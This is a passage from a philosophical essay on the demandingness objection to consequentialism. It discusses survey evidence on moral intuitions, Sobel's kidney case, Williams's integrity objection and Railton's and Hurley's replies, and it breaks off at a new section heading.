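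People might have this reaction even if it were wrong. Tanyi lists explanations philosophers have offered for it, including ignorance, muddled thinking, a failure to imagine other people's lives, and the evolutionary origins of our moral feelings. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the Demandingness Objection*, argues that the causes we can identify are unreliable, and that any other causes probably wouldn't make our intuitions reliable. He needs the second step because a judgment with one unreliable cause can still be well founded, as when a juror who dislikes the defendant is also convinced by the fingerprints.

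The intuitions behind the objection may reflect privilege. Sobel suggests that if the objection turned out to protect only people rich enough to help others, we should suspect that the people whose intuitions philosophers consult are rich or hope to be. Stories about heroic, self-made people may have led even the poor to feel that the rich matter more. Berkey (2016) argues in *The demandingness of morality* that Scheffler and Richard Miller rely on unreliable intuitions when they defend moderate moral demands. Tedesco (2011) uses neuroscience in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* to argue that intuitions should have only a modest role in moral theory.

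These arguments may prove too much. Singer's own argument gets much of its force from an intuition about a drowning child, and evolution could explain why we care about a child in front of us just as easily as it explains why we favour our own children. Self-interest is a more promising explanation because it applies to only one of the two intuitions. The verdict on the pond requires a sacrifice from us, while the verdict on Affluent lets us keep our money. Self-interest explains our reaction to Tubman less well, since we gain nothing directly by defending her. But if she failed to meet a moral standard, we would certainly fail it too, so even this reaction isn't entirely disinterested.

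### Do people find the demands unreasonable?

Bruder and Tanyi tested whether the intuition is as common as philosophers assume. In their first study, 143 students and staff at a German university each read one of four stories in four versions. In one story, a newly qualified engineer can either build an orphanage in Africa that nobody else will build or take a job in a friend's office. The researchers varied whether the job was very well paid and whether it was the engineer's dream job. Participants said what they would do, what was "overall" the thing to do, and what morality demanded.

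As the sacrifice grew, fewer people favoured making it. But even in the most demanding versions, on average fewer than half thought the self-interested choice was overall the thing to do. The highest figure for any story was 63%, for spending an inheritance on a house instead of giving it to a charity that fights deadly diseases. On average, fewer than 28% thought both that the self-interested choice was the thing to do and that morality didn't demand the sacrifice.

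In the second study, Bruder and Tanyi asked 357 people how they would divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, and paid out the €100 according to one randomly chosen participant's decision. Some participants first thought about how they would spend the money, and some believed that they had earned it. When both were true, participants said on average that they would keep €67.50, though they thought it reasonable to keep a little under €60. Across the whole study, participants thought on average that morality allowed them to keep only about €26. We can't tell from these averages how many people disagreed with consequentialism, because even someone who thinks it fine to keep €20 disagrees with it if the money would do more good as vaccines.

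In a follow-up, 265 people judged six cases modelled on textbook examples. The table gives the percentage who chose the demanding option for each question.

| Demanding option | Would do it | Overall, the thing to do | Morality demands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all your money to disaster victims | 4 | 21 | 41 |
| Volunteer for thirty years in a very poor country | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| Take an unfulfilling job in banking and donate all your earnings | 28 | 36 | 44 |
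| Suffer third-degree burns to save a second child from a fire | 70 | 78 | 92 |
| Give spare pounds to charity instead of buying chocolate | 59 | 83 | 90 |
| Volunteer instead of watching television whenever you have time | 10 | 38 | 66 |

Students might be unusual, so Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, surveyed 1,001 people chosen to match German adults in gender, age and education. One story was about whether to give your jacket to a freezing homeless person. The jacket was either an ordinary one that cost €30 or an old favourite that cost €180. Tanyi and Bruder dropped two of their eight stories because hardly anyone resisted the demand. In the most demanding versions of the other six, fewer than 55% on average thought the self-interested choice was the thing to do, and fewer than 29% also thought morality didn't demand the alternative.

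Tanyi and Bruder conclude that the intuition isn't widespread, noting that other studies of intuitions have found agreement of around 90%. Murphy's "just about everyone" does look like an exaggeration. But it is hardly a success for consequentialism if about half the population disagrees with it in the hardest cases. The survey also offered only two answers, even to the question of what morality demanded. Someone who thinks it admirable but optional to give away the jacket had no way to say so. If she chose giving it away as "the thing to do", this doesn't show that she thinks keeping it would be wrong, just as the fact that Portmore has most reason to send flowers doesn't show that he is obligated to send them.

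In all six textbook cases, more people thought morality demanded the sacrifice than thought that, overall, one should make it. In the national survey, nearly half of those who favoured the self-interested choice in the most demanding versions also thought morality demanded the other choice. Tanyi and Bruder suggest that these people accept a consequentialist morality but don't think moral reasons always override other reasons. If that is right, many people reject the authority of very demanding moral requirements, and arguing that morality really does require the sacrifices would not persuade them to make them.

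## Whether the cost to the agent can count against a moral theory by itself

Anyone who says that Affluent may buy the music lessons is thinking of what she and her children would lose if she gave the money away. Other people will lose much more if she keeps it. David Sobel argues that once we count both losses, the size of the agent's sacrifice can't be the fundamental problem with consequentialism.

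### Joe and Sally

Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), describes a case in which Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's kidneys. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. The transplant would make things better overall, so consequentialism requires Joe to donate. Most people feel that this requires too much of him.

Sally could make a similar complaint about the alternative. Suppose losing a kidney would reduce Joe's well-being by 10 units and dying would reduce Sally's by 50.

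| Moral theory | Joe loses | Sally loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism, if Joe complies | 10 | 0 |
| A theory that lets Joe refuse, if he does | 0 | 50 |

The theory that lets Joe refuse costs Sally five times as much as consequentialism costs Joe. Yet nobody presses the demandingness objection on her behalf. The obvious explanation is that consequentialism *requires* Joe's loss, whereas the other theory only *permits* Sally's, by not requiring anyone to prevent it. Sobel's argument then runs roughly like this:

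1. If only the size of a loss mattered, Sally would have a stronger complaint against a theory that lets Joe refuse than Joe has against consequentialism.
2. People who press the demandingness objection recognize only Joe's complaint.
3. So they must think that a loss matters more when a theory requires it than when a theory permits it.
4. Consequentialists deny this.
5. So the objection presupposes that consequentialism is mistaken on this point, and can't be the fundamental reason for rejecting it.

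Sobel doesn't conclude that consequentialism is true, or even that Joe must give up the kidney. The objection may point to a real fault in the theory, but the fundamental fault would be ignoring a difference between losses that morality requires and losses that it permits. Critics would have to argue for that difference directly, and if they can't, Joe's 10 units don't support their objection.

In the later paper that begins with Harriet Tubman, Sobel separates this ambitious use of the objection from a modest one. On the modest use, our reaction to Joe's case is some evidence that consequentialism is wrong somewhere, though we still have to find out where. The argument about Sally doesn't challenge this use. White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, draws a similar line by considering the opposite complaint, that consequentialism permits too much. People who are horrified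 by the surgeon who kills a patient for his organs object to that act without holding that a good moral theory should, in general, permit very little. But people who call consequentialism too demanding often hold the general view that a moral theory mustn't burden its followers too much, and this is the view Sobel attacks.

### Attempts to count only Joe's loss

Perhaps a single kidney is a misleading example, and the real problem is how much consequentialism would require someone to give up over a lifetime. Sobel replies that if everyone complied with consequentialism, the average person would do at least as well as under any other moral theory, because everyone would be bringing about the best outcomes available. Critics can make consequentialism look worse only by counting what people lose by complying and leaving out what they gain when others comply. Sobel compares this to rejecting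 a tax code for its high taxes while ignoring everything the taxes pay for.

Few people actually comply with consequentialism, so someone like Affluent who did would give up a great deal and get little back. Sobel accepts that people who comply with it now lose far more than they would by complying with its main rivals. But this comparison leaves out the people who go without help, who also lose over a lifetime. The complaint that consequentialism never allows anyone a weekend off also leaves out people like Sally, who gets no break from her kidney disease.

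A critic might say that "demand" just means "require," and that nobody requires Sally to do anything. Sobel is willing to accept this usage, but says critics must then explain why it matters how demanding a theory is. A theory could demand less in this narrow sense and still cost people more overall.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, regards the objection that a moral theory demands too much as little more than an affirmation of the status quo, yet he too doesn't count losses that morality merely permits among its demands. Sobel reports that Murphy draws a parallel with benefits. If a stranger pays my rent when morality merely permits her to, it would be odd to credit morality with the benefit. So when other people harm or neglect me and morality merely permits it, we shouldn't attribute the loss to morality either.

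Sobel makes three points in reply:

- Even if Murphy is right, the difference between requiring and permitting is a separate break with consequentialism, which is all that the argument about Sally needs.
- Permitted losses sometimes do seem to count against a theory. Imagine a code just like ordinary morality except that anyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It requires nobody to hurt him, but he would have good grounds to complain about it.
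- We can explain why benefits seem different. People tend to look after themselves, so if a code lets them take my property whenever they like, they predictably will. When someone pays my rent without having to, the credit goes to her because most people wouldn't have done it.

The second point is less convincing than the others. It seems more natural to say that the code fails to protect Joe than that it demands too much of him. But the first point is enough for Sobel's purposes.

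### The price of not harming people

Shelly Kagan and Murphy had already questioned the appeal to cost by comparing the duty to help people with the duty not to harm them. Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) criticizes Scheffler's proposal to let people give their own interests extra weight. Most of us think you needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose the stranger's life is worth 500 times as much as the $10,000 is to you. To let you keep the money, the proposal must allow you to give your own interests at least 500 times as much weight as other people's.

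Now suppose you could inherit $10,000 by killing your rich uncle. As before, you stand to gain $10,000 and someone else stands to lose his life. If only the sizes of the gain and the loss matter, you may kill him. Hardly anyone accepts this, so anyone who thinks the cost excuses people from helping needs a further reason why it doesn't also excuse killing.

Morality can require you to die rather than harm someone. Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even if she will die without it, and most people who think consequentialism too demanding agree. Murphy, quoted by Sobel, concludes that the difference between the two kinds of case must be "parasitic on some different and unrelated ground".

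Ordinary morality can also require people to risk their lives to protect others. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, imagines villagers who take turns to keep watch at night. Whoever is on guard must blow a horn if attackers come, even though the sound will draw them towards her. Everyone has agreed to this and sleeps more safely because of it. The risk to her life doesn't excuse a guard from blowing the horn when she sees attackers.

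A defender of the appeal to cost might answer that attacks are rare, so the rule hardly ever costs anyone much. York then imagines the village in a place where attackers come every few nights, and says the guard must still blow the horn. The defender could then say that ordinary morality would be this costly in only a few of the ways the world could have been. York replies that nobody can survey all those possibilities, and that costly ones are easy to find. For example, parents must look after their children, and in a famine or a war this can cost them almost everything.

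York's last step is weaker than the others, since our inability to survey every possible world doesn't show that ordinary morality is too costly across them. But even without that step, the guard's case is a problem for anyone who thinks there is a fixed limit to what morality can require. York calls objections that rely on such a limit *cost-based*. *Reasons-based* objections instead say that a cost is too high given the agent's reasons for bearing it, and York thinks only these can succeed.

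White shows that both options have problems. If there is a fixed limit, then once Affluent has reached it, she owes nothing more, however desperate other people become. If there isn't, her defenders have to compare what she would give up with the good it would do. It sounds reasonable to say that morality would be too demanding if it never allowed anyone to buy new shoes, but much less reasonable to say that a stranger's life-saving medicine isn't worth going without new shoes for. This is a stronger objection to small luxuries than to Joe's refusal, because someone could sensibly think that a kidney is too much to require for one life but not for a thousand.

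The comparison with harming shows that a high cost doesn't always excuse us, but it doesn't show that cost never excuses us. Being short of money may excuse a man from buying a round of drinks even though it doesn't excuse him from paying for his own. Critics of consequentialism could similarly say that cost counts against both duties, but that the duty not to kill is much stronger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this might work. Suppose that you may intentionally kill an innocent person only if doing so will save at least 100 lives, and that your permission to save your own life is as strong as the duty to save ten. Saving yourself could then never be enough to justify the killing. But if the killing would save 90 people including you, the extra weight of ten lives would make up the difference. Many people reject even this because they think a benefit to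 the killer can never help justify killing. They then have to explain why the cost to the agent weighs against the duty to save others but not at all against the duty not to kill. Kagan is right that both views need a constraint against harming, which they can't derive from the size of the cost.

### Costs to the person who has the duty

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also replies to Sobel. We naturally judge how demanding a duty is by how much the person who has it must give up. A duty to give up your life to save two strangers is demanding because you would die. If you may refuse, the strangers would die, but that permission isn't demanding on them because it isn't a duty of theirs. Counting everyone's losses alike would lead to something like consequentialism, so a critic can say that Sobel's way of counting isn't neutral either.

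Sobel suggests that the distinction between required and permitted losses is the familiar distinction between causing and allowing harm, applied to moral theories. The entry gives two reasons to doubt this. A duty not to kill even to save your own life is demanding, although it requires you to allow your death, not to cause it. And although Ross's theory includes a duty not to injure people, its open-ended duty to do good will presumably require Joe to give up the kidney, as consequentialism does, unless he has a special obligation that conflicts with this. So a constraint against harming isn't enough to free Joe from that requirement, and the demandingness objection isn't just the complaint about the surgeon in another form.

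This is a good answer to Sobel's suggestion about causing and allowing, but it doesn't defeat the main argument. Consequentialists can agree that "demanding" means "costly to the person who has the duty" and ask why that person's costs should get special weight. The critic still needs to claim that the cost to Joe can make it permissible for him to refuse even though Sally's loss is greater, and making that claim means rejecting consequentialism.

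Perhaps the critic doesn't have to offer any further defense. Tedesco notes that some philosophers, including Hooker, think certain moral convictions are credible before we have any theory to support them. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and someone might be more confident that Joe may keep his kidney than they are in any principle a consequentialist could use against him. If so, Sobel begs the question by asking for a further rationale. Kagan, by contrast, holds that we shouldn't rely on moral distinctions we can't explain, and warns that if nobody can defend the intuition that consequentialism demands too much, the intuition itself may be wrong.

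Tedesco sides with Kagan because of brain-imaging research on another moral puzzle. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a track where it will kill one person, or pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Joshua Greene and colleagues found that thinking about pushing the man engages brain areas associated with emotion more than thinking about switching the trolley does. Tedesco takes this as a reason to examine our intuitions before we trust them. But these experiments weren't about whether people must make sacrifices, and learning that a judgment involves emotion doesn't tell us whether it is mistaken, so they give us little reason to distrust the verdict about Joe.

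### Difficulty instead of cost

Another way to explain the difference between Joe and Sally is that Joe would have to impose the loss on himself. Sally's death would be worse, but she wouldn't have to bring herself to do anything. According to White, Brian McElwee defends a view of this kind. He holds that very few people could bring themselves to make the sacrifices consequentialism requires, and that we should take this into account in deciding what people have a duty to do and when to blame them.

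Sobel points out a strange consequence of measuring a moral code's demands by what people must impose on themselves. Suppose a code no longer requires anyone to give up a kidney, but requires everyone to take kidneys by force from people who can spare them. The new code requires less self-sacrifice, so by this measure it demands less. Yet it seems worse, and the people whose kidneys could be taken probably wouldn't find it less of a burden.

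White has three other objections:

- How willing people are to make a sacrifice often depends on whether they think they have a duty to make it. If most people don't feel moved to give away their savings, that may be because nobody has convinced them that they should.
- Motivation also depends on upbringing, culture and institutions. If these have made people reluctant to help strangers, perhaps we should criticize them instead of lowering our standards to match.
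- Doing right is sometimes very hard for almost everyone. Many people find it difficult to disobey an evil order from someone in authority, but we don't conclude that they may obey it.

These objections count against tying duties to what the average person will readily do. A more plausible limit would be what a person can bring herself to do at all. But people sometimes give kidneys to strangers, so this limit wouldn't excuse Joe unless he was unusually frightened of surgery.

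### Responsibility instead of cost

White thinks that if consequentialism is too demanding, it is because it makes us *answerable* for too much, and that we have been looking for the wrong kind of burden. You are answerable for something if other people can properly ask you to justify it, whether or not you have a good justification.

Suppose a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard and everyone else on the beach are looking away. We can ask the lifeguard to account for the death, because it was his job to watch the water. We wouldn't normally ask this of the sunbathers, though some of them may have been just as close. Under consequentialism, everyone is in something like the lifeguard's position all the time. If you buy a pair of shoes, you have to justify not spending the money on each of the other things that might have helped somebody. This is Williams's point about negative responsibility,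 but White presents this accountability as a burden in itself, whatever you have to sacrifice.

White describes two sides to this burden, the pressure of having to meet a very high standard of justification for even the most routine acts and the weight of being connected with other people's suffering. A doctor who gives the last intensive care bed to the patient who needs it most may feel terrible when the other patient gets worse. She isn't to blame, and she may be sure she chose correctly, but his decline is partly a result of her decision. Consequentialism puts all of us in a similar relation to countless strangers.

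If White is right, we can explain why duties to help seem too demanding but duties not to harm don't. A duty not to harm makes you answerable for the harm you do, which is limited, and not for everything you might have prevented. We can also explain why Sally has no similar complaint. She may die under a theory that lets Joe refuse, but that theory doesn't make her answerable for anyone else's life. White's account also implies that giving extra weight to people's own interests won't solve the problem, because they would still have to justify each pair of shoes against everything else they could have bought.

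White claims only to have found a better way to understand the objection, not to have shown that it succeeds. The account works better for the shoes case than for the kidney case. If Joe is the only person who can save Sally, it doesn't seem excessive to expect him to give her a reason for refusing. But it does seem excessive to say that "I would lose a kidney" isn't a good enough reason, and that complaint again depends on the cost to Joe. The account also risks the circularity that Sobel complains of. The lifeguard is answerable for the drowning because he had a duty to prevent it, so to show that consequentialism makes us answerable for too much, we may first have to show that we don't have all the duties consequentialists say we have.

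### Whether Joe has strong enough reason to comply

The most promising reply starts from the fact that Joe is the one who has to decide. Sobel takes it from Fiona Woollard, on whose view a moral theory asks too much if we can't, as a rule, reasonably expect people to choose to follow it. A large cost to Joe gives him a strong reason not to hand over his kidney. Sally's loss matters as well, but she isn't the one deciding, so nobody needs to show that she has reason to go along with anything. In its strictest form, the reply is this:

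1. If morality requires Joe to give up a kidney, he has decisive reason to do so.
2. Because of what it would cost him, he doesn't have decisive reason to do so.
3. So morality doesn't require it.

The first premise is an instance of moral rationalism, the claim that anyone morally required to do something has decisive reason to do it. Woollard's version may require only a weaker claim, but the reply still depends on moral requirements always coming with strong reasons.

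Sobel points out that the second premise also needs support, and that moral rationalism doesn't provide it. If people have powerful reasons to promote what is objectively good, Joe may have decisive reason to save Sally. Or we may always have very strong reason to do whatever morality requires, in which case we could infer from Joe's obligation to give up the kidney that he has such a reason. The reply works only if Joe's reasons favour his own interests and what morality requires depends on those reasons, rather than the reverse. Sobel finds each of these claims less tempting when it is combined with the other.

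The reply also has trouble with the case in which Sally will die unless she takes Joe's kidney by force. She has about as strong a self-interested reason to break the rule as anyone could have, but defenders of the reply still want to say that she must leave Joe alone. They therefore have to hold that the moral reason not to take a kidney by force is much stronger than the moral reason to give one to someone who will die without it. This difference doesn't come from the costs, so they again need a separate reason to treat harming differently from failing to help.

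Even if they can supply one, the argument still depends on its first premise, which is about morality's authority. A consequentialist can accept that Joe lacks decisive reason to give up the kidney but deny that this changes what morality requires of him. Sobel, who thinks that people's reasons depend on their own aims, finds this position attractive. On this view, Joe would act wrongly if he refused, but he might still have sufficient reason to refuse.

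Paul Hurley objects that this concedes too much. As Sobel reports, Hurley thinks we should count a sacrifice as one of morality's demands only if we have reason to make it, and that many consequentialists have wanted to tell us what we have most reason to do, not just what is moral. Sobel replies that we can discuss how demanding a standard is without first settling what reasons we have to obey it. Someone who sees no reason to follow the rules of etiquette can still argue about how much etiquette could require before it stopped being etiquette. Similarly, we may have a sense of how much of their lives morality leaves people free to arrange for themselves.

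That lets critics press the objection without moral rationalism, but they can then no longer point to Joe's reasons to explain why his loss matters more than Sally's. York keeps the connection with reasons and says consequentialism would need revising if it ever required people to bear costs they lacked sufficient reason to bear. This follows only if moral requirements always come with sufficient reason to comply. Otherwise, consequentialism could be right about what morality requires even if Joe had decisive reason to keep his kidney.

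## Williams on personal projects and integrity

Joe wants to keep his kidney because he would be worse off without it. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams describes two men who have a different reason for resisting what consequentialism requires. They are troubled by what they would be doing rather than by how it would affect their own welfare.

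### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. This zeal alarms the older man, which is partly why he wants George to have the job. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

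Jim is on a botanical expedition when he arrives by accident in the square of a small South American town. Twenty local people are tied up against a wall, and soldiers are about to shoot them to deter further protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of the captives himself. If he does, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

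Utilitarians have to say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thinks it would be wrong for George to take the job. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but denies that Jim could find this out just by asking which outcome is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) therefore warns against treating the cases as counterexamples to utilitarianism. Williams's main complaint is that utilitarians work out their answers without considering the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself.

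A utilitarian might try to reach a different verdict by counting the guilt George would feel. Williams thinks this is confused. If taking the job is best apart from the guilt, then by utilitarian standards George has nothing to feel guilty about, and a utilitarian should discourage the feeling instead of giving it weight. Williams compares George's guilt to prejudice. If most citizens can't bear the sight of a harmless racial minority, and their discomfort counts in full, the calculation might favour removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid this result by ignoring feelings that rest on beliefs a utilitarian would reject, but that would also mean ignoring George's guilt.

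George regards his reluctance to work at the laboratory as a sign that the work is wrong, not as an unpleasant experience like a headache. If he were persuaded to treat it as only a discomfort, he would already be thinking like a utilitarian.

### What a commitment is

Williams calls the things people pursue their *projects*. A utilitarian has the general project of bringing about the best outcomes, but he would have too little to promote if nobody had any other projects. Some of these other projects are everyday wants, and others are what Williams calls *commitments*, or elsewhere *ground projects*. You can be committed to a person, a cause, an institution, a career, your own genius or the pursuit of danger. A commitment needn't be your most urgent desire. A hungry campaigner may want a sandwich more than she wants to go to the next meeting, but the campaign is part of what her life is about.

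Williams's argument uses this notion as follows:

1. People act from their commitments, and take some of them seriously at the deepest level.
2. A consequentialist must treat his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among all those he could bring about, and must act against them whenever that would do more good.
3. What would do the most good depends heavily on what other people want and what they are about to do.
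4. So he must be ready to set aside any commitment because of other people's projects, including wicked ones.
5. Someone who decides what to do in this way is cut off from his own commitments as the source of his actions.
6. It is absurd to demand this of anyone.

George's case illustrates the third step. Consequentialism requires him to take the post because his family is in need and the stranger who would otherwise fill it is enthusiastic about weapons. If his family were comfortable and the post would otherwise stay empty, consequentialism would presumably forbid him to take it. Williams says that a utilitarian agent becomes a channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best available decision.

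This is what Williams means by an attack on a person's *integrity*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, he uses the word in its old sense of wholeness, not to mean honesty or the courage to stick to one's principles. He claims that utilitarians can't make sense of how a person's actions come from his projects. He isn't asking them to add integrity to the list of goods they promote.

When Williams calls the demand absurd, he might mean that it requires too much sacrifice, that it alienates people from their own actions, or that they don't have decisive reason to obey it.

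### Whether the cost is too high

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands treats Williams's essay as an influential early statement of the demandingness objection, but not only of that objection. Losing a commitment is one of the burdens a moral theory can place on people. But Williams says his point isn't how disagreeable it would be to abandon a central project, which a consequentialist has already included in the calculation. If we measure the burden in lost commitments instead of lost happiness, we face Sobel's question about Joe and Sally again, because the captives have commitments too, and those who die will lose all of them.

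George is a particularly bad example of morality demanding too much sacrifice. The job would give him a salary and take the strain off his wife and children, so refusing it may well be worse for him. And as the entry on moral demands points out, he thinks he is not just free to refuse but obliged to, because nobody should help to develop such weapons. Permission to buy the music lessons would satisfy Affluent, but permission to refuse wouldn't satisfy George, because it would leave him equally free to accept. He disagrees with consequentialists partly because he thinks they permit too much, as in the surgeon's case.

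George's exact commitments also matter. One of Williams's examples of a cause is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. If that were all George cared about, he could serve his cause by taking the job and working slowly. Consequentialism would then require him to pursue his project by unpleasant means rather than set it aside. The conflict arises because he is also committed to having no part in the research himself. Someone who thinks only the amount of weapons research matters will regard this as a concern for keeping his own hands clean, and Williams's appeal to integrity is unlikely to change her mind.

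The same entry notes that the demandingness objection doesn't depend on commitments as deep as George's. It can also concern ordinary pleasures, such as an evening of television, which few people build their lives around.

### Whether consequentialists are alienated from their own acts

Williams says the utilitarian demand alienates a man from his actions and from their source in his convictions. On this reading, the problem is how a consequentialist must think about the things he cares about, even if he has to give up very little.

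The best-known reply is Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Railton begins with John, who takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might well be hurt to hear this, much as the wife in the drowning case might be hurt by her husband's "one thought too many".

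Railton agrees that something is wrong with John's attitude, but denies that consequentialists have to share it. He contrasts John with Juan, who says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like theirs, and that people who try to save the world on their own burn out. Juan acts out of love and not to produce the best outcome. But he would try to lead a different life if he thought his own was morally indefensible.

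Juan may be what Railton calls a *sophisticated consequentialist*, someone who wants to lead the life that does the most good but isn't committed to making decisions by calculating. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. His coach tells him to concentrate on the game itself. He does, comes to love it for its own sake, and wins more often. He would have abandoned the experiment if his results had got worse, but this doesn't make his love of the game a pretence.

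Railton argues that Juan can be truly committed to Linda even if he would change his life for moral reasons, because a commitment can be genuine without overriding everything else. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since at most one of them could come first in a conflict.

Railton then considers a harder case. Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He knows that Oxfam could use the fare to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and any harm to the marriage. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly. But to stay at home and send the money, Juan would have to be less devoted to his wife, and he might then do less good over his lifetime, perhaps because he would become more cynical and self-centred. So Juan may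 have the best character available to him, even though it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing knowingly.

This is a good answer to the claim that consequentialists can't act directly from their commitments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Williams still thought the approach incoherent. In his view, a person's dispositions help give him a reason for living, so he can't step outside his life, assess them all as devices for producing good results, and then go back to living by them. That seems too strong. People can explain why marriage is good for society without loving their spouses any less, and Juan doesn't have to assess his whole life at once to ask whether one part of it is defensible.

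A better reply for Williams is that Railton has changed how Juan thinks but not what consequentialism requires. If it is absurd to demand that Juan leave his wife alone that week because the well would do more good, it is still absurd when Juan doesn't have to do the calculation himself. Similarly, a sophisticated consequentialist might be glad that George is the kind of man who would refuse the job, but would still have to say that George ought to take it.

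Railton tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out that an act-consequentialist who says the visit isn't right means only that Juan could have done something better, not that the visit has no merit. But Juan already knew when he bought the ticket that he could do something better. If this is all that "wrong" means, he can reasonably ask why it should settle what he does.

### Commitments that deserve no protection

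Some people build their lives around projects that other people would be better off without. Railton points out that we often form our ground projects when we are young, in a particular family, class or culture, and that we lose our autonomy if we never examine them. He also thinks Williams's position has an unduly conservative result. Women's demands for equality have disrupted the ground projects of many men. If we protect people's deepest projects from disruption, we seem to favour the men who are comfortable with the old arrangements over the women whose lives would improve if those arrangements changed.

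A defender of Williams can answer that he never claims that commitments always take priority, since he thinks that Jim should probably shoot. He rejects the idea that people must give up their commitments *just because* doing so would produce a better total. A husband who has always relied on his wife's obedience should give it up because she has a right to be treated as an equal, even if the men in their society stood to lose more happiness than the women would gain. A utilitarian who counts only happiness would then have to side with the men. Williams remarks that a strict utilitarian has to count the satisfactions of destructive people as a reason to let them have their way.

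This answer is convincing about the husband, but it gives integrity a smaller role in the argument. If a wife's claim to equality can defeat a man's deepest project, perhaps a thirsty villager's claim to water can as well. Williams can't say which commitments people may keep without an account of which claims defeat them, and the essay doesn't provide one. He says only that he hopes to suggest other ways of thinking about such dilemmas, not to solve them.

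### Whether people have decisive reason to obey

Paul Hurley thinks the essay is really about the authority of consequentialist morality. In his view, Williams is asking why the fact that an act is morally required, by consequentialist standards, should settle what a person does. Hurley defends this reading at length in his book *Beyond Consequentialism*. Kumar (2012), in *Beyond Consequentialism*, a review of the book, explains the argument, which comes to this:

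1. A person's reasons for action come, by sound deliberation, from projects and commitments that she judges worth caring about.
2. The impartial ranking of outcomes gives her a reason to act only if bringing about the best outcome is one of her projects.
3. This project is about everybody's other projects, but that doesn't make the reasons it provides any stronger.
4. So when an act is wrong by consequentialist standards, this gives her at most one reason among others, and it may not be decisive.

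The third step is that the consequentialist's project doesn't automatically outrank George's opposition to weapons or Juan's marriage just because it takes account of both. Similarly, a librarian's work may concern every book in the building, but it doesn't follow that cataloguing them matters more than the novel she is writing at home. In Kumar's summary, Hurley concludes that consequentialism threatens to alienate people from morality's demands, not from their own projects.

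Hurley says in *Two Senses of Moral Verdict and Moral Overridingness* that consequentialists can't assume that people have decisive reason to do what their theory requires. They have to argue for it, and Hurley thinks Williams shows that they often can't. Marshall (2025) reaches a similar view by rejecting Sophie Grace Chappell's interpretation that Williams thinks there can be no reason to obey impartial morality. Marshall thinks Williams allows that there may be such reasons, but denies that they have the authority to make us ignore the reasons our commitments give us.

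This reading explains why Williams cares so little about the size of the sacrifice, and why he isn't satisfied to learn that consequentialists can be loving husbands. A footnote to the essay also gives it some support. Discussing the principle that "it's me" is never a *morally* intelligible reason, Williams adds that some writers deny that "it's me" is an intelligible reason of any kind. He suspects that they do so because they give the moral point of view overwhelming importance.

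George is also a difficult case for this reading, because he thinks refusing is morally right, not that he has sufficient reason to do something morally wrong. Hurley can reply that George's moral convictions are among the commitments that give him reasons, and that only the *consequentialist* requirement lacks authority over him. That is a fair reply, but it means that George and the consequentialist also disagree about what morality requires. Juan fits the reading better, because he could agree that he morally ought to pay for the well and still think he has good enough reason to visit Linda.

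Consequentialists can also reject the claim that all of a person's reasons come from her own projects. That claim resembles a thesis Williams later defended, that nobody has a reason to do something unless it connects, through sound deliberation, with something she already cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that his attack on utilitarianism can be restated as the complaint that utilitarians expect people to act on reasons that have no such connection. Many philosophers think that people do have reasons without this connection. Hurley notes that Singer once held that reason concerns only how to achieve our ends, so his argument about famine showed at most what people *morally* ought to give. In later work with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer came to think that the impartial point of view is the rational one. If he is right, George may have decisive reason to take the job whatever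 he cares about. But as Hurley says, this has to be shown, and the calculation about weapons research doesn't show it.

Railton offers another response. In a footnote, he grants that acting rightly may sometimes mean going against a person or project that someone couldn't abandon without devastating the self. In such a case, he says, acting wrongly may be the most reasonable thing to do. He also suggests that some of the debate Williams started is about how moral requirements relate to rational ones, not about what morality requires. A consequentialist who agrees with him can accept most of Hurley's reading without changing her view of which acts are right.

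Hurley instead thinks that consequentialists have misdescribed morality. He argues that a better account would give each person's own point of view a place in deciding what is right, so that moral requirements would keep their authority. Kumar finds this approach appealing but questions what Hurley seems to assume, that if morality has rational authority, nobody can have good reason to let something else they care deeply about matter more. Kumar asks what we would lose by admitting that people sometimes have such a reason.

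## What it means for moral reasons to override other reasons

Philosophers who say that morality is "overriding" may mean any of several claims. One is very hard to believe, and another may be true by definition. So if we admit that people sometimes have good reason to put something else above morality, what we lose depends on which claim we are giving up.

### Considerations and verdicts

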